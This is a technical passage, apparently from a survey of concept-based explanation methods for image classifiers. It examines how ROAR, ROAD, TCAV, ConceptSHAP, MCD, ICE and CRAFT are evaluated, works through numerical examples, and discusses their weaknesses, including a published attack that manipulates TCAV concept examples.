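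Real heatmaps gave similar results. Three standard kinds seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps did far better than random.

Retraining can still miss important features. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. The study also required training 2,700 networks, five for each of its 540 altered datasets.

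### Holes with a recognisable shape

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the hole left by removing part of an image can itself reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can get every answer right from the position of the hole, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

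They describe this using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels are missing, and x′ the filled-in image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side, which the test measures, is how much the filled-in image reveals about the class. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third term can cancel out the second, but if the filling is easy to recognise, the mask can be read off the image. The third term is then zero, and the measurement includes all the information in the mask.

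To see how large the effect is, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images.

To make the holes hard to find, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing pixels together. They call the test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

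The better filling made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filling colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. One method came last of four in one ranking and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Results with and without retraining also agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal), so Rong and colleagues skip retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

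ROAD only partly solves the problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a heatmap, or spreading out its peaks, tends to improve its score on both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring adds no information about the network, so at least part of the score must come from the shape of the removed area.

These studies' findings about heatmaps are also relevant to ACE. Ghorbani and colleagues did not retrain Inception-V3, so it could not have learned to classify images by their holes. But a network already trained to recognize zebras may still classify a zebra-shaped hole as a zebra. The adding test has the same weakness, because revealing all the zebra skin also reveals the animal's outline. Pasting the pieces at random mostly avoids this problem.

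### What the random order controls for

If the harm came only from blanking parts of an image, removing five random concepts would do as much harm as removing the top five. A gap between the two curves therefore means that the ranking contains some information about what affects the network, which answers the crudest version of the off-distribution objection.

The comparison with a random order doesn't help with the figure of 80%, which still combines the loss of the concepts with the effect of the holes. It also doesn't rule out differences between the holes. The top five concepts may cover more of the image than five random ones, or lie on the object while the random ones include sky and grass. Any ranking that put parts of the object ahead of the background might then beat a random order, even if it ranked those parts wrongly. The edge filter in the ROAR study is a warning here, because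 it matched or beat three kinds of heatmap without using the network. For ACE, a comparable control would rank concepts by their area.

In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) use a stricter control. They study programs that look for crimes and accidents in video, and describe each video as a network of agents, actions and outcomes. Removing the items that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six programs far more than removing the same number at random. They also checked that the random removals disturbed the programs' inputs by about as much, so the disturbance itself is less likely to explain the difference. But the difference disappeared when they left out a training step designed to make their descriptions sensitive to such removals, and they do not claim to have removed a concept cleanly.

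### TCAV as a ranking

The order of removal comes from TCAV scores, which can be unstable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens because the score counts only the sign of each derivative, not its size. When a concept has almost no effect, the derivative is close to zero, and a slight change in the CAV can flip its sign. More example images make the CAV more stable, but the sign can still be random.

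Their alternative replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A derivative of zero counts as one half, a large negative one as nearly 0 and a large positive one as nearly 1. The five zebra photographs from the earlier example have derivatives of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and −2.5, so their ordinary TCAV score is 0.8. With α = 1, the votes are about 0.84, 0.76, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.01. Their average is 0.54, which describes this mixed evidence better. As α grows, the result approaches the ordinary score.

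TCAV and the deletion test also differ in that TCAV measures the effect of adding slightly more of a concept, while the deletion test measures the effect of removing all of it. If a zebra photograph already has more than enough stripes, adding more may not change the score, although removing them all would lower it sharply. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) narrows this gap by moving the activations a finite distance along the CAV and measuring the change in the output.

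The significance test that Kim and colleagues run with fresh random photographs helps to weed out meaningless CAVs, but passing it doesn't show that a concept is important. *Cause and Effect* (2021), for example, trained a network on captioned pictures in which no dog ever had the caption "cat". The derivative of the "dog" score towards that caption was still positive for every sample, which is consistent but apparently wrong.

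Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, show that someone can also manipulate the result deliberately. Their attack alters only the example images that define a concept, not the network. They changed each pixel in photographs of corgis by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to move the activations towards the average for honeycombed textures. The CAV for "corgi" then pointed towards "honeycombed", and corgis appeared important for recognising honeycomb at every layer tested. The attack also worked with dumbbells and bubbly textures.

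The attack can also hide a concept that matters. Brown and Kvinge moved images of stripes towards the average of 1,000 unrelated photographs, and stripes no longer seemed important for zebras. Images altered using one network also misled TCAV on two others, so an attacker doesn't need access to the network under examination. The strength of the effect varied with class, concept and layer.

Brown and Kvinge used a version of TCAV that averages the derivatives, so taking their size into account does not prevent this. The usual version is vulnerable too. In *GCAV* (2025), a similar attack raised the score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 at one layer of GoogLeNet. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points to another possible attack, through the random images on the other side of the boundary, which are chosen fairly arbitrarily.

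ACE cuts its examples out of training photographs, so an attacker would have to tamper with those photographs in a way that survives cutting and resizing. The attack is possible because a TCAV score depends on where the examples lie in activation space, while people judge the concept by how the examples look. That mismatch is probably a bigger worry for ACE than sabotage.

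## ConceptSHAP and MCD: measuring how much of the prediction the concepts account for

Suppose an analyst hides the wheels, the logo and the siren in photographs of police vans, one at a time, and the network's accuracy falls each time. All three concepts matter, but the list may still omit most of what the network uses, such as the shape of the roof or the street around the van. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore score a set of concepts as a whole in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, and call it complete if it contains enough information to recover the network's predictions.

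### The completeness score

The score measures how well the network still classifies when everything in a layer except the concepts is discarded. In the convolutional networks used here, a layer's activations form a grid, with one list of numbers for each overlapping patch of the image. One late layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 49 patches with 512 numbers each.

A concept is again a direction in activation space. For each patch, the method scores how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction. It sets low scores to zero, since a weak match only means that the concept is absent. With ten concepts, this reduces 25,088 activations to 490 concept scores.

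The rest of the network, h, cannot use concept scores directly because it expects a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small network, q, to convert the scores back into activations. It has two layers and 500 hidden units, while the classifier itself stays fixed. If u(x) stands for the concept scores of image x, the new prediction is h(q(u(x))). The completeness score is

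η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any q can achieve, A_model is the original network's accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing.

For example, suppose a network tells 50 kinds of animal apart with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. If the concept scores give 79% accuracy, completeness is (0.79 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.875. It would be 0 if the concepts did no better than guessing and 1 if they did as well as the network.

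Completeness can also reveal concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two shapes is present, and each shape appears in half the images, independently of the other. Either answer is equally likely if you know about only one shape, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV would probably miss both concepts. Adding a little of the first shape makes "yes" more likely when the second is absent and less likely when it is present, so the TCAV score would be about 0.5, the same as expected for a meaningless direction.

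One weakness of the score is that it compares predictions with the true labels instead of the network's own output. A network and its concept-based copy could each be right on 90% of images but wrong on different ones. Completeness would then be 1 even though they disagree on 20% of images. This is a problem when explaining a mistake, such as the astronaut labelled "shovel", because making the same mistake as the network does not raise the copy's score.

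Another weakness is that completeness measures information and not use. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and two classes. The best q then just picks the more common answer among images with the concept and the more common answer among images without it. In the earlier experiment with coloured bars, colour alone would give the right answer 90% of the time if there were equally many bars of each kind. Its completeness would be (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, although the network had learned to ignore colour. (This assumes that the network is always right and that the layer still contains information about colour.)

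### Learning the concepts and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find the concepts. Their method adjusts the concept directions and q together to maximise

(log-probability of the correct class) + λ₁ × (closeness) − λ₂ × (overlap).

Closeness is the average similarity between each concept and the patches that match it best, so it favours concepts whose examples the network represents similarly. Overlap is the average similarity between pairs of concepts, and subtracting it discourages duplicate concepts. The analyst chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Unlike ACE, the method needs no segmentation and finds one set of concepts for all classes.

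The next step is to divide the completeness score among the concepts. Measuring each concept alone would give no credit to either shape in the example above, and measuring the loss when each is removed would give no credit to two concepts that duplicate each other. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The concepts join the list one by one, each gets credit for the completeness it adds, and the final share is its average over all possible orders. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For m concepts, the share of concept i is

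s_i = Σ_T [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [η(T with i) − η(T)],

where T runs over every set of the other concepts and |T| is the number of concepts in it.

As an invented example, suppose the logo and the siren on a police van provide the same information, while the wheel provides something else:

| Concepts on the list | Completeness |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| wheel | 0.3 |
| logo, or siren, or both | 0.6 |
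| wheel and logo, or wheel and siren | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 |

With three concepts, the formula weights what a concept adds by 1/3 when it joins an empty list, 1/6 for each list of one, and 1/3 for the list of two. The logo adds 0.6 to an empty list, 0.6 to a list with only the wheel, and nothing to any list that already has the siren. Its share is 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.3. The siren also gets 0.3, as does the wheel, which adds 0.3 to every list.

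The three shares add up to 0.9, the completeness of the full list. Shapley values are the only way to divide the score so that the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, concepts that never add anything get nothing, and a concept's share of the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares of each. But the shares are easy to misread. The logo alone recovers twice as much as the wheel, yet gets the same share because it splits its credit with the siren. ACE's three kinds of sea surface would probably split their credit too, and each might then look unimportant.

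Calculating the shares exactly soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows, since 50 concepts form about a quadrillion sets. Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression instead. For a single class, they use only images of that class. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) objects that even per-class shares overlook the structure of individual images, and applies Shapley values to the concepts in one image at a time.

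### Captions the network could read

An importance score is easier to check on a network whose reasoning is already known. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each. They trained four networks on the same classes but varied how reliable the captions were. In one version, every cab had the caption "cab". In another, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

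A network could learn to recognise the picture, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant that the network didn't need the caption. They then made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores.

The TCAV scores agreed well with the accuracy test. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

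Heatmaps did much worse. The 52% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from 50 people who looked at heatmaps from two of these networks. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

This is good evidence that TCAV can tell two very different concepts apart. But the known answer is only approximate, because high accuracy without captions doesn't show that the network ignored them. A network that could use either the picture or the caption would also do well. The researchers also supplied both concepts, so the experiment could not test whether a method finds the right concepts or leaves any out.

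### Five shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues tested this with artificial images in which each of fifteen shapes, such as a cross, had a 50% chance of appearing, in a random colour and position. The network had to answer fifteen yes-or-no questions about every image, and the answers depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one answer was "yes" if shape 3 was present, and another was "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The network answered almost perfectly, so it must have been using those five shapes, and it did not need the other ten.

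Each method then had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Each student saw concepts from two methods, so eight students evaluated each method.

The researchers also calculated an alignment score, which needs no human judgement. It measures how accurately the best-matching concept for each of the five shapes predicts whether that shape is in an image. Guessing would score about 0.5.

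| Method | Correct shapes found (out of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (out of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.8 | 4.8 | not calculated |

The middle column shows that students agreed with one another almost as often about ACE's concepts as about those from the completeness-based method, even though ACE found only about three of the five shapes. A person looking at ACE's patches would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The other methods failed by finding the same shape twice, mixing two shapes in one concept, or choosing a shape that had nothing to do with the answers.

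The test favours the winning method in some ways. Its concepts were trained to predict the answers, while K-means and PCA only found patterns in the activations. Several of the questions involved the "exactly one of two" rule, which TCAV handles badly, and ACE relied on TCAV to choose its concepts. Every method was set to find five concepts, but nobody would know the right number for a real network.

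More importantly, the shapes appeared independently of one another. A shape that the network did not use therefore gave no information about the answers, and choosing it would not have increased completeness. In photographs, by contrast, grass tends to appear with rabbits and jerseys with basketballs. The test shows that the method can find the right concepts in the easier case, where nothing else is correlated with them.

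Another experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 network with 90% accuracy. The search was for 70 concepts, and removing near-duplicates left 53. Completeness was above 0.9 across a wide range of settings, but it fell considerably when the completeness term was dropped from the training objective.

One concept showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. As with the basketball jerseys, the grass may only be correlated with these classes, and the researchers did not remove it to check. Another concept showed an oval head with large, dark eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels share.

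### What the learned map can add

The small network q can learn to predict the class and then give h activations that reliably produce that class. If it does, h hardly restricts the result, even though Yeh and colleagues keep h fixed so that the score depends on the network under examination and not just on the data.

A person reading the explanation doesn't have q. In the shapes experiment, the reader would learn that shapes 2 and 3 matter, but not that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. The learned map can supply that rule, which can raise the concepts' completeness score. Kumar and Ahuja want such maps to be simple for this reason. Their version had about a million adjustable numbers, and they found that random concepts could score higher than perfect ones.

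In principle, an analyst could reduce the problem by using a fixed rule to turn concept scores back into activations. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, study methods that already include such a rule. They compare the resulting outputs with those of the original network, which also avoids the problem with true labels. They prove that

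completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify that difference. Fidelity error is the resulting difference in the outputs. Completeness error is the smallest output difference that any map from the concepts to the outputs could achieve.

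They tried five ways of finding concepts in a ResNet-50, including K-means, PCA and NMF, with between 5 and 50 concepts. Replacing the fixed rule with a learned map reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the learned map adds little, at least for these methods.

A complete explanation, with low reconstruction error, is useful only if it is also short and people can understand its entries. A list of all 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 would reproduce the output perfectly, but nobody could understand it.

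### MCD: concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction may not be enough to represent some concepts. The wheels on a van can be large or small, dark or shiny, and seen from the side or at an angle, and a network may represent these differences with several numbers. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a linear subspace, the set of all points that can be reached by combining chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane.

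MCD groups the activations from each position in the last hidden layer using sparse subspace clustering. This method tries to write each position's list of activations as a combination of as few other lists as possible, then groups lists that can be built from one another. Two lists can end up in the same group even if they are far apart, as long as they lie in the same subspace. PCA then finds the main directions in each group, which define the concept.

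The concepts rarely fill the whole activation space, so MCD adds a residual, made up of every direction at right angles to all of them. Any list of activations a then splits in exactly one way into concept parts and a residual part:

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m + a_res.

(This requires that no concept's directions can be built from those of the others.) In many networks, the last step for each class is to average the activations over all positions, multiply them by a list of weights w, and add a constant b, called the bias. The class logit therefore splits in the same way:

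logit = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a_m + w · a_res + b.

Each term is one concept's contribution to the logit for that image. The weights belong to the original network, so there is no learned map.

For example, suppose the layer has four activations. The "wheel" concept covers the first two, "logo" covers the third, and the residual covers the fourth. If an image has activations (2, 1, 1, 4) and the weights for "police van" are (1, 2, 2, 1), the wheel contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, the logo contributes 2, and the residual contributes 4. The total is 10, plus the bias.

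Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score for a class, based on how much of the weight vector lies outside the residual:

η = 1 − |w_res|² / |w|².

In the example, |w|² is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 and |w_res|² is 1, so completeness is 0.9, yet the residual provides 40% of the total for this image. The two differ because completeness uses only the weights, while a contribution also depends on the size of the activations. This version of completeness is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular prediction the concepts explain.

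In a real example, MCD explained a ResNet-50's classification of a police van using five concepts, which looked like windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The two livery concepts contributed most. The residual covered mainly the background and was the only part to lower the logit. The number of concepts was chosen to give a completeness of about 0.5, so the residual still contained about half of the weight vector's squared length.

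### The comparison with ACE and ICE

Vielhaben and colleagues compared MCD with ACE and ICE on ten ImageNet classes. ICE finds concepts by matrix factorization, and they used its PCA version, in which each concept is a single direction at right angles to the others. Kumar and Ahuja note that ICE's developers found NMF concepts easier to interpret than PCA concepts, so the comparison did not use the best version of ICE.

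The first comparison was a deletion test, in which the researchers removed parts of the images and filled the holes with a program that continues the surrounding colours and edges. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, which is fairer than counting the concepts removed because concepts differ in size.

Accuracy fell faster for MCD than for ACE. With ICE, it fell after the first concept and then levelled off, because one concept covered the whole object and the rest hardly mattered. Some of MCD's lead over ACE may come from the ranking and not from the concepts, because MCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, while ACE used the same TCAV ranking for every image in a class.

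The second comparison counted how many concepts each method needed to reach a completeness of 0.5. MCD needed 4.8 on average and ICE needed 146.7, about thirty times as many. ACE provides no way to calculate this number.

The difference looks much smaller if we count directions instead of concepts. An MCD concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them contain about 212 directions, more than ICE's 147. The researchers recognise that one large enough concept could reach any level of completeness. They judged from example images for three classes that MCD's concepts were neither too broad nor too narrow, but they did not test this judgement with other people.

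The number of concepts needed also depends heavily on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts had a completeness of 0.89 in one ResNet-50 and 0.49 in another trained with a newer procedure. A low score may therefore mean that the network spreads its information widely, rather than that the method performed badly.

### What the residual holds

MCD's contributions would add up to the logit for almost any concepts, so the exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones. If an analyst replaced the wheel and the logo with random directions, the residual would change to make up the difference and the sum would still be exact. Kůr and colleagues show that this happens because the concepts and the residual together rebuild the activations perfectly and the last step of the network is linear.

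The residual can also be very large. The networks in the comparison had 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer, so concepts with about 212 directions would leave more than 1,800 dimensions in the residual. Kumar and Ahuja make this objection to MCD, its successor HU-MCD and ICE, which all account for the full logit only by including a part that users cannot interpret. MCD shows where in the image the residual is active, but a heatmap of the background doesn't show what the network detected there.

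Even the named concepts can be hard to interpret. MCD illustrates each one with the images where it is most active, measured by the length of the concept part. In a concept with two dimensions and weights (1, −1), the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same length, but the first raises the logit by 3 and the second lowers it by 3. Images with either activation could appear as typical examples of "wheel". In the experiments, maps of where a concept was active had an average correlation of only 0.45 with maps of where it raised the logit.

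A stricter test would leave out the residual and compare the sum of the named contributions with the logit. In the police-van example with four activations, the wheel and the logo provide 6 of the 10 points, so the error is 4. Kůr and colleagues prove that, when the last step is linear, the typical size of this error is at most the length of w times the reconstruction error. In their ResNet-50 experiments, the typical error was about a quarter of that limit.

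## ICE, CRAFT and FACE: finding parts and sub-parts by matrix factorization

ACE assigns each segment to a single concept, even if the segment shows both a wheel and the road beneath it. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can represent such a segment as a certain amount of wheel plus a certain amount of road. ICE, CRAFT and FACE all use NMF to find their concepts.

### Sums without subtraction

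Suppose a layer has only three activations, and three pieces of photographs produce these values:

| Piece | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| wheel and road | 2 | 2 | 2 |

NMF looks for a few concepts, each a list of activations, that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce every row. Two concepts are enough here. If "wheel" is (2, 1, 0) and "road" is (0, 1, 2), the first row is twice "wheel", the second is "road", and the third is the sum of the two.

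For n pieces, p activations and r concepts, NMF approximates the table A as

A ≈ UWᵀ.

U has n rows and r columns, and records how much of each concept each piece contains. W has p rows and r columns, one column per concept. (The ᵀ swaps W's rows and columns.) The analyst chooses r, the number of concepts. The algorithm then searches for the U and W that minimize the total squared error ‖A − UWᵀ‖² while keeping every entry at zero or above. Each column of W is a direction in activation space, so it serves as a CAV without anyone having to collect example images for it.

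K-means with two clusters would group the mixed piece with the road, because the road is slightly closer to it (a distance of 2.2, against 2.8 for the wheel). The explanation would then miss the wheel in that piece. PCA can describe mixtures, but its directions can include negative values. The first direction for this table is about (0.87, 0.21, −0.46), or roughly "more wheel and less road". A photograph can't contain a negative amount of road, so a concept like this is hard to illustrate.

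In NMF, one concept can never cancel part of another. The first row has a zero for activation 3, so a concept with a positive value there can't contribute to that row without adding error. Real activations contain many zeros, because layers often replace negative numbers with zero. NMF therefore tends to find concepts that involve few activations and to describe each piece with few concepts, so the results often look like parts.

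However, NMF can merge two parts into one concept. Suppose every wheel in the photographs stands on a road, so that the first row is (4, 3, 2), which is twice "wheel" plus "road". The original concepts still fit perfectly, but so do (4, 3, 2) and "road", since the third row is half of (4, 3, 2) plus half of "road". NMF may therefore return "wheel on road" as a single concept. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF solutions may not be unique, though their own results varied little from run to run. Finding the best solution exactly is also impractical for large tables, so programs adjust U and W in turn until the error stops changing much.

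### ICE: a row for every position

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) applies NMF to the grid of activations in a late convolutional layer. Each position in the grid becomes a row of A, so a layer with 49 positions gives 49 rows per photograph. The amounts in U form a coarse map of where each concept appears, and ICE doesn't need to segment the image first.

"Invertible" refers to mapping concepts back to activations. An analyst can compute UWᵀ, pass it through the rest of the network and compare the resulting prediction with the original. ACE does not allow this check, because an activation cannot be rebuilt from its cluster label alone.

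ICE's developers compared several ways of reducing activations to concepts, using computational tests and a study with human participants. They concluded that NMF did best on interpretability and on fidelity, meaning how closely the rebuilt activations reproduce the network's output. The case for NMF seems stronger on interpretability than on fidelity. PCA gives the smallest squared error for a given number of directions, so it has an advantage in fidelity whenever small errors in the activations lead to small errors in the output. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, tested ICE with NMF and with PCA on two networks and four classes of animal, using 32 concepts. PCA had the higher fidelity in all eight comparisons. For macaws in Inception-V3, for example, PCA scored 98.0% and NMF 93.3%.

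Akpudo and colleagues argue that sums of concepts are too simple to describe activations. They replace NMF with a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the activations and rebuilds them non-linearly. But its fidelity was within half a percentage point of CRAFT's in all eight of those comparisons, and CRAFT was ahead in three, so plain sums seem to lose very little at the late layers they tested.

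Fel and colleagues raise a different objection, that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. It isn't obvious why this should happen. ICE puts all positions into one table, and a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so similar patches of grass should produce similar rows. But a patch's activations also depend on its surroundings, which may differ between the top and bottom of a photograph.

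### CRAFT: crops of whatever the network calls a shovel

CRAFT stands for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization. To explain the class "shovel", it starts with the images that the network classifies as "shovel", regardless of their labels. Fel and colleagues chose these images because they want to explain the network, not the people who labelled the data. An analyst who looked only at correctly classified shovels could miss the biases behind the network's mistakes.

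CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops of these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. The crops don't need the grey padding that caused trouble for ACE with the skin-cancer networks. Many modern networks also train on random crops, so these inputs should be closer to their training data than a wheel surrounded by grey.

Random crops don't follow object boundaries, so one crop may contain half a wheel, some road and a pedestrian's foot. NMF can represent such a crop as a mixture.

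In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each activation over all positions in the crop, which gives one row of A per crop but loses information about where in the crop something appeared. NMF then finds 25 concepts, and CRAFT illustrates each one with the crops where it is strongest. For "chain saw", the main concepts looked like two parts of the saw (the engine and the blade) and four things that are not part of it (a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk).

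To describe a new image x, CRAFT keeps W fixed and looks for the amounts u that minimise

‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², with no entry of u below zero.

This is a non-negative least squares problem, which is much easier than the original factorization because only u is unknown.

### Looking for sub-parts in earlier layers

ACE and ICE both require the analyst to choose a layer. Fel and colleagues argue that this choice can produce unreadable concepts, because a classifier has to separate the classes by its final layer. Images of the same class therefore produce increasingly similar activations toward that layer, and things the network represented separately in earlier layers may merge.

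Their remedy is to take a confusing concept apart at an earlier layer:

1. Pick a concept from the first factorization that is hard to understand.
2. Keep the 10% of crops that contain most of it.
3. Compute the activations of those crops at an earlier layer.
4. Apply NMF to the new activations to get sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues illustrate this with the class "parachute". If an analyst began with 2,000 crops from images classified as parachutes, the second factorization would use the 200 in which the chosen concept is strongest. By the late layer, the network might have merged the canopy with the sky behind it or the person hanging below. If the earlier layer still represents them differently, NMF may be able to separate them. The analyst can repeat the procedure on any sub-concept that is still unclear, building a hierarchy.

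ACE looks for smaller concepts by cutting smaller pieces out of the image and examining them all at the same layer, so it can isolate a wheel bolt that is only a minor feature of any larger crop. CRAFT keeps the same crops but examines them at earlier layers. This can separate two textures that cover the same area, which no segmentation could do. A CRAFT sub-concept may be a variety of its parent rather than a part of it, such as striped parachutes as opposed to plain ones.

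The hierarchy also depends on which things appear together. An earlier layer represents information about the selected crops that later layers discard. Finding "sky" among the sub-concepts of a parachute concept shows that the crops contained sky and that the earlier layer responded to it, but not that the later layer used the sky to compute the parachute concept. An analyst could test this by removing the sky sub-concept from the earlier layer and checking whether the parachute concept becomes weaker.

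Fel and colleagues instead tested whether people found the sub-concepts coherent. They recruited 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. In the first task, each participant saw five crops and had to find the one from a different concept of the same class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Participants | Found the odd crop among concepts | Found it among sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
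| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| Non-experts | 61.1% | 67.0% |

The improvement was statistically significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18), so the evidence for it is fairly weak. ACE scored 99% on a similar task, but with different images, more choices and trimmed clusters.

In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. Both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Almost any successful division of a group would produce this clear preference, because the crop resembles the smaller group more closely by construction. Neither task involves the network's predictions.

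### Measuring importance by turning concepts up and down

Fel and colleagues object to TCAV's use of derivatives because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and the noise increases with distance from the output. This matters for CRAFT because its recursion moves to earlier layers.

When the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's averaged activations, TCAV scores at that layer also can't rank 25 concepts. The derivative along a concept is then the same for every image, so every concept scores either 0 or 1.

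CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, which comes from a field called sensitivity analysis. For each concept, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the amount of the concept by it. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it alone. If M is the list of masks, the new output is

Y = h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ),

where ⊙ means that each concept's amount is multiplied by its own mask. The total Sobol index of concept i is

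S_i = E[ Var(Y | M₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for the masks of all the other concepts. The numerator holds those masks fixed, varies only the mask of concept i, and measures how much the output varies. It then averages this variance over many settings of the other masks. Dividing by the total variance gives the share of the variation that involves concept i.

For example, suppose the output for an image is 3M₁ + M₂. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the two concepts contribute variances of 9/12 and 1/12, which give indices of 0.9 and 0.1. If the output is instead M₁ × M₂, each concept matters only when the other is present, and both have an index of 4/7. These add up to more than 1 because the total index counts each interaction in full for every concept involved.

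Unlike the TCAV score, the index takes the size of an effect into account, and it covers the whole range from full strength to complete removal. But it makes the strongest concept look more dominant than it is. In the first example, a contribution three times as large gets an index nine times as large. The index also ignores the sign of an effect, so an output of 3M₁ − M₂ would give the same indices, although the second concept now counts against the class. Finally, the masks vary independently even if two concepts always occur together, so some masked activations are off-distribution.

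To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and repeated them five times. They removed concepts from U and rebuilt the activations, so they didn't have to mask parts of the photographs. The class logit fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score, and it rose faster when they added concepts in Sobol order. The same was true when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other methods.

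This is good evidence that the Sobol index ranks a given set of concepts better than TCAV does. The test somewhat favours the Sobol index, because the index is computed by weakening concepts in U and the test removes them from U. The result is also little evidence of whether the concepts themselves are the right ones, since both rankings used the same concepts and the test started from the rebuilt activations, which already lacked whatever NMF failed to capture.

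Another check ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The concepts it found for "chain saw" were mostly groups of crops with similar colours, so CRAFT does not find engines and blades in every network.

### A heatmap for each concept

To show where a concept appears in an image, CRAFT must calculate how the amount of the concept changes when a pixel changes. Tracing a change from pixels to activations is routine. Tracing it from activations to concept amounts is harder, because the amounts, u, are found by searching for the best fit rather than by using a formula.

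Fel and colleagues solve this with implicit differentiation. The best fit has to satisfy certain equations, written F(u, a) = 0, where a is the list of activations. If the activations change slightly, u must change so that the equations still hold. This gives the rate of change directly:

du/da = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ (∂F/∂a).

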